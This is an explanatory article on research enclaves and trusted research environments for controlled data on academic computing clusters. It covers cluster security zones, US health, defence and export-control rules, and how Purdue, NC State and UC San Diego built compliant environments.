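# Secure research enclaves and project-isolated storage on academic computing clusters

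## What a research enclave is and how a shared cluster works

A research enclave is a separate computing and storage environment, with its own access rules, that a university or laboratory builds for controlled data. Data are controlled when a law, a contract or a data-use agreement limits who may handle them. A data-use agreement is a contract that states who may use a dataset, for what, where, and when they must destroy it. Patient records are the usual example of controlled data, and others include human genomes, export-controlled engineering data and some unclassified defence information.

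The University of Nebraska's *Controlled Research Enclave* is a typical case. Researchers may not keep its data on personal computers, removable media or personal cloud storage. The university may log network activity and access to the data, and anything entering or leaving must go through an approved transfer procedure. Ordinary research data and published manuscripts stay outside because most research does not need the protection. The equivalent in Britain and much of Europe is the trusted research environment (TRE), where approved people analyse data and staff check every export. SATRE's *Frequently Asked Questions*, which accompany a British community specification for TREs, list "secure data environment" and "data safe haven" as other names. They also define a TRE as including the rules and procedures as well as the machines.

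Much large-scale academic computing runs on clusters that hundreds or thousands of people share. An enclave departs from how those clusters normally work.

### One job on a shared cluster

A cluster is a set of computers, called nodes, joined by a fast network so they can work on one problem together. Suppose a doctoral student wants to train an image classifier on a few terabytes of photographs. From her laptop, she connects to a login node, a machine that many people use at once and that accepts connections from the outside network. There she edits her code and writes a short script to request eight nodes with graphics processors (GPUs) for twelve hours. She submits the script to the scheduler, a program such as Slurm that keeps a queue of requests and assigns nodes as they become free.

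When her turn comes, the scheduler starts her code on eight compute nodes. On some clusters, these nodes have no disks of their own. The nodes read the photographs from a parallel file system, which all the nodes share and many can read at once. Lustre and GPFS (now IBM Storage Scale) are common examples. As the nodes compute, they exchange intermediate results over a high-speed interconnect such as InfiniBand or Slingshot. They often use remote direct memory access, in which one node's network card writes directly into another node's memory. The finished model is saved to the parallel file system, and the student copies it off the cluster through a data-transfer node. Many centres don't put conventional firewalls in front of their data-transfer nodes, because inspecting the traffic would slow it down.

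*High-Performance Computing Security* (Guo, Chandramouli and colleagues, 2024), Special Publication 800-223 from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), is the standard description of how a cluster is laid out. It divides a cluster into four zones. *High-Performance Computing (HPC) Security Overlay* (Guo, Licata and colleagues, 2025), a draft that adapts NIST's general security controls to clusters, sets out who may enter each zone.

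| Zone | What it contains | Who may enter |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Login nodes, data-transfer nodes, web portals | All authorised users, and administrators |
| Management | Scheduler, configuration, logs, authentication services | Administrators only |
| High-performance computing | Compute nodes and the interconnect | Administrators, and users on the nodes the scheduler has assigned to them |
| Data storage | Parallel file systems and archives | Administrators only; users reach their files from nodes in other zones |

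The student in the example never logs in to a storage server. Her files appear on the login node and the compute nodes because both have mounted the parallel file system, which means they have attached it so that its contents look like local folders. Everybody else's files appear there too, and permissions keep her out of them.

### Why clusters are open

Staff on an office network run a short list of approved programs, but cluster users write their own. Prout, Reuther and colleagues at MIT Lincoln Laboratory, which has run shared supercomputers for more than two decades, write in *HPC with Enhanced User Separation* (2024) that "every HPC user is a software developer" (HPC is high-performance computing), although most of them did not train in software. Users run first drafts of their own code, large open-source packages, and commercial programs that nobody on site can modify. At a university,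 a new class of students starts learning every autumn. Operators cannot vet all of this software, so they let people run what they like and rely on the operating system to keep users apart.

Linux, which runs on nearly all clusters, uses numeric IDs to control access to files. Each account has a user ID and belongs to one or more groups, which have their own IDs. Each file has an owner's ID, a group ID, and permission bits that set whether the owner, the group and everyone else may read, change or execute it. When a program tries to open a file, the kernel (the core of the operating system) compares the program's IDs with the file's and uses the permission bits to allow or refuse access. The owner sets these bits, so a careless owner can open a file to the whole cluster with one command. Guo and colleagues note that these permissions, enforced by the operating system, are often the only boundary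 between one user and another.

Root, the administrator account on a Linux machine (user ID 0), bypasses the ordinary permission check. On a laptop this affects only one machine, but on a cluster the consequences spread, because most parallel file systems rely on the node that mounts the storage to enforce permissions. Anyone who controls a node therefore controls the check. According to Guo and colleagues, root on one compute node may amount to root on every system in the cluster, depending on the configuration, and a rogue machine that mounts the file system has complete control of all the data on it.

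The other gaps are smaller. By default, users can list one another's running programs and queued jobs. A GPU keeps the previous job's data in memory until it is cleared. The libraries that pass messages between nodes do not encrypt the data or verify the process at the other end. Direct memory access between nodes can also bypass the kernel and its protections.

Operators accepted much of this for the sake of speed. Prout and colleagues report that the patches for Spectre and Meltdown, two hardware flaws in processors, slowed systems by 15 to 40 per cent, and that some industries preferred to run without them. That choice is sensible for a climate simulation whose output will be public anyway, but it is a poor one for hospital records, especially since intruders do attack these systems. In May 2020 they forced supercomputing centres in several European countries offline. In *FRIDGE*, a talk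 on bringing TREs to British supercomputers, Madge explains that an ordinary cluster is not a TRE because it is shared and public, is built for performance, and has few controls on data going in or out.

### What counts as an enclave

The word "enclave" has an older and looser sense in computer security. Shirey (2007), in *Internet Security Glossary, Version 2*, defines it as a set of system resources that operate in one security domain behind a single, continuous perimeter. A well-run open cluster fits that description, and Guo and colleagues do in fact call the whole cluster an "HPC security enclave". A perimeter is thus not enough to make a research enclave. It takes four things together:

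- The computing and the storage both lie inside the perimeter, so that nobody has to carry the data out in order to work on them.
- People get in because someone has approved them for a particular project. An account on the institution's general cluster does not admit them.
- Data cross the perimeter only by routes that the operator controls and records.
- The institution built the environment for controlled data, and named people answer for what happens there.

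The UChicago Research Computing Center's Secure Data Enclave consists of two Linux clusters that run independently of Midway, the university's general cluster, and a Midway account does not work on either. Once a project has a data-use agreement, an ethics approval or a procurement contract, its lead researcher can request a workspace. The lead researcher then confirms each member's eligibility before staff create that person's account.

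Enclaves also all control what may leave, though they differ in how strictly they enforce this. *Secure Research Environments Series Design Phase* (Armbruster, 2026) summarises a series of workshops for American universities that covered six enclave patterns, from remote desktops to batch clusters. All six need a defined boundary, a policy on what may leave, a common layer of identity, logging and network controls, and a decision about which of a cloud provider's or campus IT's controls to rely on. The policy on what may leave can require a member of staff to open every file, or only a signed promise to follow the procedure, so two enclaves can both satisfy the definition but give different levels of protection.

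An encrypted folder or file system is not an enclave. An encrypted folder protects files only while they are closed. Encrypting a whole cluster file system does not separate its users from one another, as Guo and colleagues point out. That requires a separate key for each user or group. With separate keys, an administrator cannot read the stored files, but a program has to decrypt data to compute on them, and on an ordinary node root can then read them from memory. An encrypted folder also does not restrict where its owner puts the decrypted copy.

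A trusted execution environment (TEE) is a processor feature that keeps a program's memory encrypted and hidden from the machine's owner. It is easily confused with a research enclave because the industry also calls it an enclave. *You do understand that people don't trust technology?* (2026) quotes an NVIDIA passage that uses "trusted execution environment or secure enclave" for the same thing. *MammothDP* (2026) describes TEEs as working on the assumption that the operating system or the administrator may be malicious, whereas a research enclave normally depends on its administrators being trustworthy. A research enclave can contain a TEE, and Madge lists confidential computing, which uses TEEs, among the future plans for FRIDGE.

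A research enclave holds sensitive but unclassified information. Classified networks, which follow separate rules, carry information that a government has classified for national security. NIST's cluster guidance does not apply to national security systems unless the responsible federal officials approve it.

An enclave can still be connected to a network. Nebraska may allow researchers to connect from off campus with multi-factor authentication, depending on the project. *Use Cases for High Performance Research Desktops* (Henschel, Lindemann and colleagues, 2024) describes how Indiana University has used a remote graphical desktop to bring researchers from multiple universities into one enclave, where they ran ordinary statistics packages.

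### Two hard cases

A private group directory on an open cluster is the simplest arrangement that resembles an enclave. The administrator creates a group, adds the project's members, and sets the permission bits so that only they can read the folder. Lincoln Laboratory has built an unusually strict version, in which users can share files only through approved project groups. Each group has one or more data stewards, usually the project's leaders, who approve every member. Changes to the kernel stop users from giving everyone access to their files, even by accident. Prout and colleagues acknowledge that some leaks remain, including file names in shared temporary folders and certain direct traffic over the interconnect.

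Such a directory has a good rule for who gets in, but it still does not meet the definition of an enclave. The members' jobs run on the same scheduler and network as everyone else's, so the perimeter covers the stored files but not the work done on them. Permission bits also control only who can read a file, not what a reader then does with it, so a member can copy the folder to a laptop through the data-transfer node. An institution could fix this by applying enclave rules to the entire cluster, but then the cluster would be the enclave and the directory would be one project's share of it.

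UCR Research Computing's *Secure Enclave Data Ingress & Decryption Protocol*, from the University of California, Riverside, forbids researchers from downloading controlled genomic data or protected federal information to an office workstation, a laptop or a standard campus server. The university treats a violation as a severe security breach. The ban applies even to an internet-connected workstation in a locked office with an encrypted disk and one authorised user. Such a machine keeps computing and storage in the same box and has one advantage over the cluster, which is that no strangers use it.

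The workstation's network connection is the problem, because a browser, an email program or a folder that syncs to the cloud can send the data anywhere despite the locked door. If the university closed the connection except for one supervised transfer route, logged what passed through it and put someone in charge, the workstation would meet the definition of an enclave, though a very small one. It still might not satisfy the rules attached to a given dataset, and Nebraska warns its researchers that standard lab computers may not.

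### Model weights are files

The student's finished classifier is also data. A trained AI model consists of numbers, called weights or parameters, that training has adjusted, and on disk they are one file or a set of files. Whoever has the files, together with suitable hardware and software, can run the model. Their size follows from a multiplication:

size in bytes = number of parameters × bytes per parameter

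A model with 70 billion parameters takes up 140 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter, or 70 gigabytes at one byte. Both sizes are modest for a cluster. The Chicago enclave gives each lead researcher 500 gigabytes of storage per system, enough for three copies of the larger version. Copying that version over a link of 10 gigabits per second, a speed that Guo and colleagues associate with the slower kinds of cluster storage, would take just under two minutes.

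The file system handles model weights like any other file. They have a numeric owner ID, a numeric group ID and permission bits, and root can read them. In the final version of NIST's security overlay, Guo, Licata and colleagues (2026) name both safeguarding AI models and protecting sensitive data as reasons to secure a cluster.

At least one national machine is being tested for both purposes. Watson, Kawafi and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-tenant Kubernetes Use Cases for AI, Secure Computing and Data Services*, describe two trials on Isambard-AI, a British supercomputer in Bristol. One is a TRE for medical and health research, in a tenancy (a reserved, isolated part of the machine) that they call a "secure enclave". The other hosts AI models in a sandbox and is intended for users from the UK's AI Security Institute. Both build on the same method of separating tenants on the interconnect.

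Researchers who work on patient records usually want to take away a table or a graph, and the records can stay where they are, but those who train a model often want to take away the model itself. Can a design made for patient records and defence data also protect model files on clusters that otherwise stay open?

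## The rules that make research data controlled

Universities usually build enclaves because a hospital, federal agency or defence company will share data only on terms that a general-purpose cluster cannot meet. Those terms shaped the enclave's design, so they also affect whether it suits model files.

In the United States, most restrictions on research data come from health privacy law, rules on government information, export controls, or contracts with data suppliers. These regimes developed separately. A file can fall under several at once, and a system that complies with one may still violate another.

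### Patient records

Whether the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act of 1996 (HIPAA) applies to health information depends on who holds it. The law binds "covered entities", which are health plans, most hospitals and doctors, and the clearinghouses that convert billing data between formats. It also binds their "business associates", the contractors that handle patient data for them. A diagnosis is therefore protected health information in a hospital's database but not in a sociologist's survey. A university that runs a hospital can declare itself a hybrid entity, so that HIPAA binds only its health-care components. If its computing centre stores patient records for the hospital, the centre must be one of those components.

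Under HIPAA, a hospital can release records for research in several ways. The patient can sign an authorisation, or an ethics or privacy board can waive the need for one. If the hospital strips out 18 kinds of identifier, or an expert determines that the risk of identifying anyone is very small, HIPAA no longer applies to the data. The hospital can also release a limited data set, which leaves out names, street addresses, record numbers and other direct identifiers but may keep dates, towns and postcodes, which many studies need. The recipient must sign a data-use agreement, promising to use the data only for the stated purpose, to safeguard them, and not to identify or contact anybody. A recipient that is not itself a covered entity is bound by that agreement rather than directly by HIPAA.

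HIPAA's Security Rule sets the requirements for computer systems. An organisation must analyse its risks, give each user a unique identity and verify it, record activity on systems that hold patient data, and plan for emergencies. Some specifications, including encryption, are "addressable", which means the organisation must adopt them if doing so is reasonable and appropriate. If it isn't, the organisation must document why and use an equivalent measure if a reasonable one exists.

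The encryption requirement is loosely worded. A thief took an unencrypted laptop from the MD Anderson Cancer Center in Texas, and two unencrypted memory sticks went missing. Together the devices held data on more than 33,000 people. The Department of Health and Human Services fined the centre $4.3 million, but a federal appeals court threw out the penalty in 2021, partly because the rule required only "a mechanism" for encryption and the centre had one.

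If a penalty is upheld, its size depends on the degree of fault, up to a little over $2 million a year for repeated violations of the same provision. Someone who takes records to sell them can go to prison for up to ten years. After a breach, the organisation must notify the patients within 60 days. If the breach affects 500 or more people, it must also notify the department within the same period.

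In January 2025 the department proposed to remove most of the flexibility. Its draft would make nearly every specification mandatory, including encryption, multi-factor authentication and network segmentation, and would require organisations to have plans for restoring critical systems within 72 hours. The federal regulatory agenda later set a target of May 2026 for the final rule. Under the proposal, a final rule would take effect after 60 days and organisations would have a further 180 days to comply, so a rule published on 1 May would not require compliance until late December 2026. For now, computing centres that hold patient records follow the existing rule.

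### Government information

Federal agencies once used many labels for sensitive papers, such as "for official use only". A 2010 executive order replaced them with a single category, controlled unclassified information (CUI). The Defense Department, which now calls itself the Department of War, uses the definition in federal regulation. Under that definition, CUI is information that the government holds, or that others create or hold for it, if a law, regulation or government-wide policy requires or permits an agency to safeguard it. At a university, it might be test data from a weapons programme.

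A university takes on CUI duties through a contract. The Defense Department's standard clause, DFARS 252.204-7012, requires the contractor to meet NIST SP 800-171, report a cyber incident within 72 hours, keep images of the affected machines for at least 90 days, and pass the same duties to any subcontractor that handles the information. A university that subcontracts for a company can therefore take on these duties without dealing with the Defense Department.

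NIST SP 800-171 has 110 requirements in Revision 2, the version that defence contracts use. Many are ordinary practice on an office network, such as multi-factor authentication, logs, locked rooms and wiping disks before disposal. Others fit a shared cluster badly:

- The operator must prevent unintended transfers of information through shared system resources. Data that a job leaves behind in a GPU's memory are one example.
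- The network must refuse all traffic except what the operator has specifically allowed.
- The operator must control which programs run, using a list of either forbidden or permitted software, although cluster users write their own.
- Encryption that protects CUI must use modules validated under a federal standard, which rules out a good deal of otherwise sound software.

A cluster can still comply, but its operator would have to either impose the list on every user, including climate scientists and first-year students, or isolate part of the machine for CUI.

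### The suspended certificate

For years defence contractors graded their own compliance. They start at 110 points and subtract one, three or five for each requirement they miss, so the score can be negative. According to *Defense Contractor Cybersecurity* (2026), a report by the US Congress's audit office, the GAO, the Department of Defense established the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) in 2020. For ordinary CUI, CMMC is a way to check that contractors have met the 110 requirements that already applied to them, and it adds no new ones.

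The scheme took a long time to reach contracts. The rule that created the current programme took effect on 16 December 2024, and the accompanying contract rule followed in September 2025 (Federal Register, 2025). Phase I began on 10 November 2025 and relies on self-assessment. A contractor with CUI assesses itself every three years, and a senior official affirms the result every year. The contractor may leave some requirements unmet at first if it meets them within 180 days. Phase II, due a year after Phase I, would have made many contractors pay an accredited outside firm to do the assessment.

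On 13 July 2026 the department suspended Phase II. Its chief information officer, Kirsten Davies, blamed "prohibitive compliance costs", especially for small businesses, according to Air University's *War Department Changes Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification Requirements*. The suspension did not change the underlying duties. The department set up a task force at the same time and gave it 60 days to recommend "realistic, scalable security measures", according to McGuireWoods' *DoW Suspends CMMC Phase II Requirements, Launches 60-Day Review* (2026). DefenseScoop's *Pentagon task force to review CMMC hits the ground running* (2026) reports that the members came from several parts of the department, the Small Business Administration and the White House, and that Davies promised to publish the task force's report.

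The department also asked for comments by 14 August. The law firm Holland & Knight (2026) lists the questions, which included whether self-assessments improve security in practice and which requirements cost the most for the least benefit. The department received more than 1,100 responses, totaling over 10,000 pages. Davies told reporters that more than half supported the pause, according to SC Media's *Pentagon weighs CMMC reforms after industry feedback* (2026).

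*EDUCAUSE Responds to CMMC Program Review* (Cummings, 2026) summarises a joint response organised by EDUCAUSE, the American association for technology in higher education. Defence research at a university often takes place in open buildings also used for teaching, and with partners in other countries. EDUCAUSE argued that managing and documenting compliance often costs more than the security measures themselves. It also objected that contracting officers insert CUI clauses into research contracts that involve no CUI and are not expected to produce any. If that is common, some universities are paying for enclaves they don't need.

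Ending outside certification would not settle these complaints. Cummings points out that institutions would still have to pay to meet the 110 requirements, and that self-assessment exposes even a careful university to suits under the False Claims Act, which penalises false statements to the government. EDUCAUSE therefore asked for a safe harbour for institutions that follow published guidance in good faith. NCMBC's *CMMC Updates*, a briefing from a North Carolina body that helps businesses win military contracts, also concludes that enforcement now depends more on accurate self-assessments.

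In October, Federal News Network's *RFI offers path forward for DoD with CMMC* (2026) reported that the task force had outlined short- and medium-term steps. *CMMC Pause*, a summary of that reporting by the security company Hive Systems, lists clearer marking of CUI, more consistent guidance for assessors, credit for work done under other security frameworks, a move to Revision 3 of NIST SP 800-171, and possibly a narrower restart of Phase II. The department had approved none of these options by the end of October.

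The same summary casts some doubt on the reason for the pause. Internal summaries of 997 responses showed contractors complaining about software licences, specialised systems, paperwork and uncertainty over what needed protection, and some also named the assessors' fees. Most of these burdens come from requirements that have bound defence contractors for years and still apply while the certificate is suspended. A university planning an enclave for defence work would be unwise to assume that the pause exempts it from them.

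### A rule for the rest of government

DFARS clauses cover only defence contracts. A companion rule for most other agencies has been in preparation for years, and *Major rules for federal contractors handling sensitive data* (Starks, 2026) describes its status in October 2026. A January 2025 draft gave contractors eight hours to report an incident and required them to report suspected incidents too. In June 2026, as part of a wider overhaul of contracting rules, the government published a new version that extended the limit to 72 hours from discovery. Contractors that handle CUI would also have to meet NIST SP 800-171.

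Procurement lawyers told Starks the final rule could arrive by the end of 2026, and would probably arrive no later than the end of President Trump's term. Industry is still resisting parts of it. The Aerospace Industries Association asked for 30 days to report instead of 72 hours, and the US Chamber of Commerce complained that contractors would have to report to separate agency contacts instead of one central office.

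NCMBC expects the government-wide rule to move toward Revision 3 while defence contracts stay on Revision 2. If that happens, a university with both defence and other federal contracts may have to document the same enclave against both revisions of the list. The rule would also extend the list to universities that do no defence work.

### Export controls

The International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR), which the State Department administers, cover military equipment and the technical data needed to design, build or repair it. The Export Administration Regulations (EAR), under the Commerce Department, cover civilian and dual-use technology. Both apply to exports of information as well as goods. Emailing a controlled drawing to Canada or carrying it there on a laptop is an export.

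Showing a controlled drawing to a foreign student in a US laboratory can also count as an export to the student's country, which practitioners call a "deemed export". The rule applies to most people on student or work visas, but not to US persons, who include citizens, permanent residents, refugees and people with asylum. The EAR use a person's most recent citizenship or permanent residency to determine nationality, while the ITAR count every citizenship the person holds or has ever held. An engineer who was born an Iranian citizen and later became French is French under the EAR and both French and Iranian under the ITAR.

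Most university research is exempt from export controls under the fundamental-research exclusion, which covers the results of basic and applied research that the university ordinarily publishes and shares widely. The university loses the exclusion if it accepts a sponsor's restrictions on publication or certain government controls on who may see the results. The exclusion does not cover the inputs to the research, so a sponsor's controlled drawing remains controlled even when a professor uses it in a project whose results anyone may read.

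Neither set of regulations contains a general checklist for computers. In practice, they require that no foreign person sees the data without a licence or an exemption. This is a problem for a cluster because its administrators can read everything on it. The State Department has taken the position that a release occurs when a foreign person actually opens the data, not when they are merely able to. A university that employs a foreign administrator is therefore not automatically in breach, but it relies on that person never opening the data and on logs good enough to show this. Many institutions prefer to let only US persons administer machines that hold ITAR data.

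The EAR since 2016 and the ITAR since 2020 have not treated sending or storing unclassified technical data abroad as an export if the data are end-to-end encrypted. The data must stay encrypted from the sender to the intended recipient, nobody in between may have the means to decrypt them, and the encryption must meet a stated standard. The sender also may not deliberately store them in Russia, China or other listed countries. PreVeil, which sells encrypted email and file storage to more than 3,000 defence contractors, is one of the companies that rely on this exception and promote it. The exception suits storage and transfer, but it doesn't cover data that a simulation has decrypted on a compute node.

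A wilful violation of either set of rules can bring 20 years in prison and a $1 million fine. Civil penalties under the ITAR exceed $1.2 million per violation. John Reece Roth, a plasma physicist at the University of Tennessee, received a four-year sentence in 2009 after he let Chinese and Iranian graduate students work with controlled data on military drones and took some of the data to China.

### Data-use agreements and human genomes

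A data-use agreement can impose any of these conditions on data that no statute covers, and stricter ones on data already covered by statute. It binds the signatories and the staff they are responsible for. After a breach, the institution usually loses access to the data and sometimes its standing with the supplier. Breaching a government agreement may also bring criminal penalties.

The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS) runs Medicare, the US health insurance programme for older and disabled people. Before it releases Medicare files that identify patients, CMS reviews the study and the recipient's plan for protecting the data. The data use agreement names a custodian who is responsible for the files. Researchers may not publish a table cell that describes between one and ten patients, because such a small count can identify someone. In 2024 CMS announced that it would stop shipping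 these files and require researchers to work in its own enclave, but it postponed the change after researchers objected to the cost and the restrictions.

Researchers get access to genomes in a similar way. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research, keeps many of them in dbGaP, a database that links genetic data to traits and diseases. A researcher applies with a description of the project, and a committee of federal employees decides whether it fits the consent participants gave. Approval lasts a year at a time. NIH separately restricts what researchers may do with generative models trained on such data.

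On 25 January 2025 NIH made its computer security terms much stricter. A researcher who requests or renews access must now attest that the system holding the data meets NIST SP 800-171 or an equivalent international standard. NIH added the standard to its own access terms without reclassifying the genomes as defence information. As a result, a university medical school with no defence contracts needed a system built to a defence contractor's standard. Riverside's ban on downloads to ordinary campus servers is the kind of rule that results.

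The repositories that supply the data have also had to change. In a September notice, NIH (2025) set common standards for the controlled-access repositories it supports whose access requests are reviewed by federal employees. Standard access procedures became compulsory on 1 November 2025, and security and data-submission standards on 25 February 2026. A repository that cannot comply may move its data to one that can. The notice does not cover cloud workspaces that hold data only temporarily.

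In December 2025 NIH proposed a broader policy. According to Seger (2026), in *NIH Seeks Input on Draft Policies to Protect Human Participant Research Data*, the draft would specify which kinds of data about research participants always need controlled access and give criteria for deciding about the rest. It would also remove duplication from the older genomic policy. NIH took comments until 18 March 2026 and asked, among other things, what extra resources institutions would need to manage more controlled data. The draft is not binding, so applicants work from the 2024 and 2025 notices until NIH issues a final version.

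### Countries of concern

Since April 2025 a Justice Department rule, 28 CFR Part 202, has limited the transfer of Americans' sensitive data to six countries: China, Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Russia and Venezuela. It applies above certain quantities, such as human genomic data on more than 100 people or health records on more than 10,000. The rule covers de-identified and encrypted data too.

The rule prohibits some transactions, such as selling the data to a buyer in one of the six countries or giving such a buyer access to bulk genomic data. It permits certain employment, vendor and investment agreements if the American party meets federal security requirements. Work under a federal grant or contract is exempt, which covers much university research. Violations carry civil penalties of several hundred thousand dollars or twice the value of the transaction, and wilful violations carry up to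 20 years in prison.

NIH's own policy has no such gap for its genomic data. In April 2025, the agency barred institutions located in countries of concern from its controlled-access data. Both rules work very differently from the ITAR. The Justice Department counts anyone in the United States as a US person, regardless of citizenship, and NIH's bar depends on where the institution is.

### Europe's secure processing environment

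American rules mostly let approved recipients keep a copy of the data on their own systems, and then regulate those systems. The European Health Data Space, an EU regulation that entered into force in March 2025, will instead require researchers to get a permit from a national health data access body and analyse the data inside a "secure processing environment", which is a TRE. Only people named in the permit may enter. They may take out only non-personal data, such as aggregate statistics, and the operator must keep access logs for at least a year.

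The regulation also lists permitted purposes, including scientific research and training algorithms, and forbids others, such as advertising and setting insurance premiums. Fines for the worst violations can reach €20 million or 4 per cent of worldwide turnover. Most of the provisions on research use will apply only from March 2029, so until then European researchers will continue to work under a mix of national arrangements.

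### Three datasets at one university

An American university might hold a Medicare claims extract that identifies patients, a set of genomes from dbGaP, and an ITAR-controlled drawing of a missile part. A defence contractor supplied the drawing under a contract with the CUI clause.

| Dataset | Who may touch it | From where | What must happen at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicare extract | People whom the agreement covers, under a named custodian | The site that CMS approved, and never from outside the United States | Destroy all copies by the agreed date and send CMS a certificate |
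| dbGaP genomes | The approved investigator and supervised staff at the same institution; collaborators elsewhere apply for themselves | A system that meets NIST SP 800-171 or an equivalent, at an institution outside the countries of concern | Close the project with NIH and destroy the local copies, apart from any that law or institutional policy requires the university to keep |
| ITAR drawing | US persons who need it for the contract, and foreign persons with a licence or exemption | A system that meets NIST SP 800-171; opening the drawing abroad may need a licence or exemption | Return or destroy it as the contract directs and wipe the disks; any copy that remains is still controlled |

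Now a doctoral student arrives from Shanghai on a student visa. The university can add her to the genome project, since neither NIH nor the Justice Department considers her citizenship while she works at an American institution. She can use the Medicare extract once the agreement covers her. She cannot see the drawing without an ITAR licence, and in practice the university could not get one, because American policy is to refuse them for Chinese citizens. If she goes home to visit her parents, she must not use the Medicare data until she returns. If she later takes a post at a university in Shanghai, NIH will not give her new employer the genomes.

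The university could put all three datasets in one enclave built to NIST SP 800-171, provided CMS also accepted its plan. The datasets could share much of the infrastructure, including the logs, authentication and locked room. Each would still need its own end date and its own access list, because letting everyone use all the data would break all three sets of terms. For example, a Canadian system administrator could look after the genomes but would count as a foreign person for the drawing.

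### Persons, places and purposes

Rules about who may access data are the easiest for computers to enforce. A university can check a person's passport once and add their account to the right group, and the operating system then controls access. The university must still keep the group up to date and apply the same rules to administrators. Rules about location are harder to enforce. An enclave can keep the files in a known building and refuse connections from foreign addresses, but a user abroad who connects through a computer in the enclave's country appears to be in that country.

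Rules about purpose are even harder to enforce. The genome project may have permission to study only breast cancer, because that is what the participants agreed to. If one of its members uses the data to study ancestry, she breaks the agreement, but every permission check still succeeds because she logs in from the same office with the same account and opens the same files. An institution can make this less likely by giving each project only the data it needs and reviewing what it exports, but it has to rely on the researcher's word for much of what she does with the data in between.

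## Where the boundary is drawn: separate clusters, cloud enclaves and certified shared clusters

A university that adopts NIST SP 800-171 has to decide which of its machines the requirements apply to. This set, called the assessment scope, includes every machine that stores, processes or transmits controlled data, and the machines that protect them, such as the server that checks passwords. CASC's *NIST SP 800-171* (2025), guidance from an association of academic computing centres, adds people and buildings to the inventory.

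With a smaller boundary, the university has fewer machines to configure and assess, and fewer researchers work under the restrictions. The 110 requirements in Revision 2 break down into 320 assessment objectives, and the university must document how it meets each one or when it will. On an open cluster, a single controlled file on the parallel file system could bring nearly every node into scope.

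The university's system security plan describes the boundary and how each requirement is met inside it. The plan of action and milestones lists the requirements not yet met and sets dates for meeting them. In 2025 CASC reported that NIH was accepting plans with dates for unmet requirements, while the Defense Department wanted a numerical score. Two enclaves described as following the standard may therefore be at quite different stages of meeting it.

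A project can meet some requirements through inherited controls, which are safeguards that someone else already maintains. If it runs in a guarded building, for example, it can rely on the building's guards and locks in its own security plan. Cloud providers supply some inherited controls, but CASC warns that they vouch for only a subset of the required controls. A university can supply others, such as the patching, logging and upkeep of the security plan that come with the central enclave in CU Boulder's *The Preserve*.

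Some equipment is hard to classify. The University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Summary of Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) workshop* described a scoping exercise in March 2026. The categories included machines that hold CUI, machines that protect it, "specialized" assets and everything out of scope. Laboratory test equipment often counts as specialized because it may handle controlled data but can't run ordinary security software.

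### Purdue moves from the cloud to a shipping container

Purdue University built its first environment for CUI, called REED, in 2015 and 2016. The university had little time and little space on campus, so it rented capacity in AWS GovCloud, a part of Amazon's cloud for regulated American data. In *Cloud to Ground Secured Computing*, Ellis, Route and colleagues (2021) describe what happened next from the point of view of the staff who ran REED.

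The main complaint was cost. Purdue's researchers were used to its community clusters, where they paid for compute nodes and the university paid for the building, staff and network. REED charged them an annual fee plus their project's cloud usage. The one group that ran distributed computations there was billed an average of nearly $4,500 a month, and no request for GPUs went further than a cost estimate.

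REED was also awkward to use. Staff had to vet, document and install every software package individually. Two people had to approve each file before it left the enclave, and researchers revising a report on deadline often could not find a second approver. Passwords expired every 60 days, and about 24 per cent of email threads to the support staff were requests to reset them.

The replacement, Weber, is a separate cluster on campus. It started with two login nodes and four compute nodes in a data centre built inside a shipping container, which only US persons on an access list may enter. The team reused the design of the community clusters but gave Weber its own firewalls, software repositories and configuration system. The community clusters can access one another's data but not Weber's. Purdue also dropped several familiar services, including a web portal and the Globus file-transfer service,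 because they started network services on users' behalf.

Ellis and colleagues report that the move halved the cost to faculty, who now pay a flat annual rate. One authorised person can send files out, and logs and extra training replace the second approval. Users still dislike the VPN (the encrypted connection into Weber), which cuts off their other network connections while they use it. Windows programs run in virtual machines that can take minutes to start and can be slow to respond.

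The halved price is encouraging, but it is the price to faculty, and Purdue subsidised REED as well. Without the total cost of either system, we cannot tell how much of the reduction came from lower costs and how much from a larger subsidy. Weber was also small, and most of the work took place on its login nodes.

Purdue has since returned to the cloud for collaboration and virtual machines, combining Weber with a Microsoft government cloud in a hybrid system called PHASR. According to Purdue, more than 150 researchers and support staff use PHASR. In July 2026 an outside assessor gave the university a perfect score on all 110 requirements. The department suspended the requirement for outside certification that same month.

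### NC State stays in the cloud

North Carolina State University developed its cloud enclave, the Secure University Research Environment (SURE), in 2018. According to NC State's *SURE provides safe haven for research*, the enclave reached full compliance with the defence clause and NIST SP 800-171 in July 2021. A month earlier, the security team had lost the main employee assigned to SURE. The university had already hired the consultancy Deloitte to assess the enclave, and it extended the contract to cover the gap. It later created new posts and began rechecking the requirements in four groups.

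SURE passed an outside CMMC assessment in spring 2025, one of the first at an American university. A member of the security staff told NC State that there was "no blueprint" for it. The university's director of research compliance admitted that unclear roles had caused inefficiency and confusion even when the environment was compliant.

CASC estimates that an on-site enclave takes at least a year to build and that a cloud provider's ready-made parts can shorten this. NC State's experience suggests that the time saved is mostly in setting up the machines. Its enclave still took about three years to reach full compliance, and the university turned to a consultancy because one employee left.

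Cloud enclaves work best when researchers mainly write documents and analyse files of modest size. The University of Alabama's *Secure Research* lists a price of $2,086.11 per user per year for Microsoft Office, backups and, if needed, a virtual desktop. San Diego State University doesn't charge researchers for its enclave, but they pay for the cloud resources they use.

Cloud enclaves may be less suitable for heavy computing. CASC cites studies that put the cloud at three to eight times the cost of running a comparable cluster on site. NC State's *Research Security* warns that SURE, although configured to meet NIH's terms, may not suit genomic research. Training a large AI model has similar needs, since many GPUs must work on a lot of data for a long time. Virginia Tech's *Accessing NIH Controlled-Access Datasets* describes a way around the problem, in which researchers log in through an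 enclave and can send larger jobs from there to a compliant cluster.

### San Diego adds compliant nodes to a shared cluster

In a third approach, the University of California San Diego designated its campus research cluster, the Triton Shared Computing Cluster (TSCC), as compliant with NIST SP 800-171 in January 2026. The San Diego Supercomputer Center (SDSC) runs TSCC and offers compliant nodes alongside ordinary ones. Other operators, including those at Oak Ridge and in Britain, reserve a protected part of a national machine.

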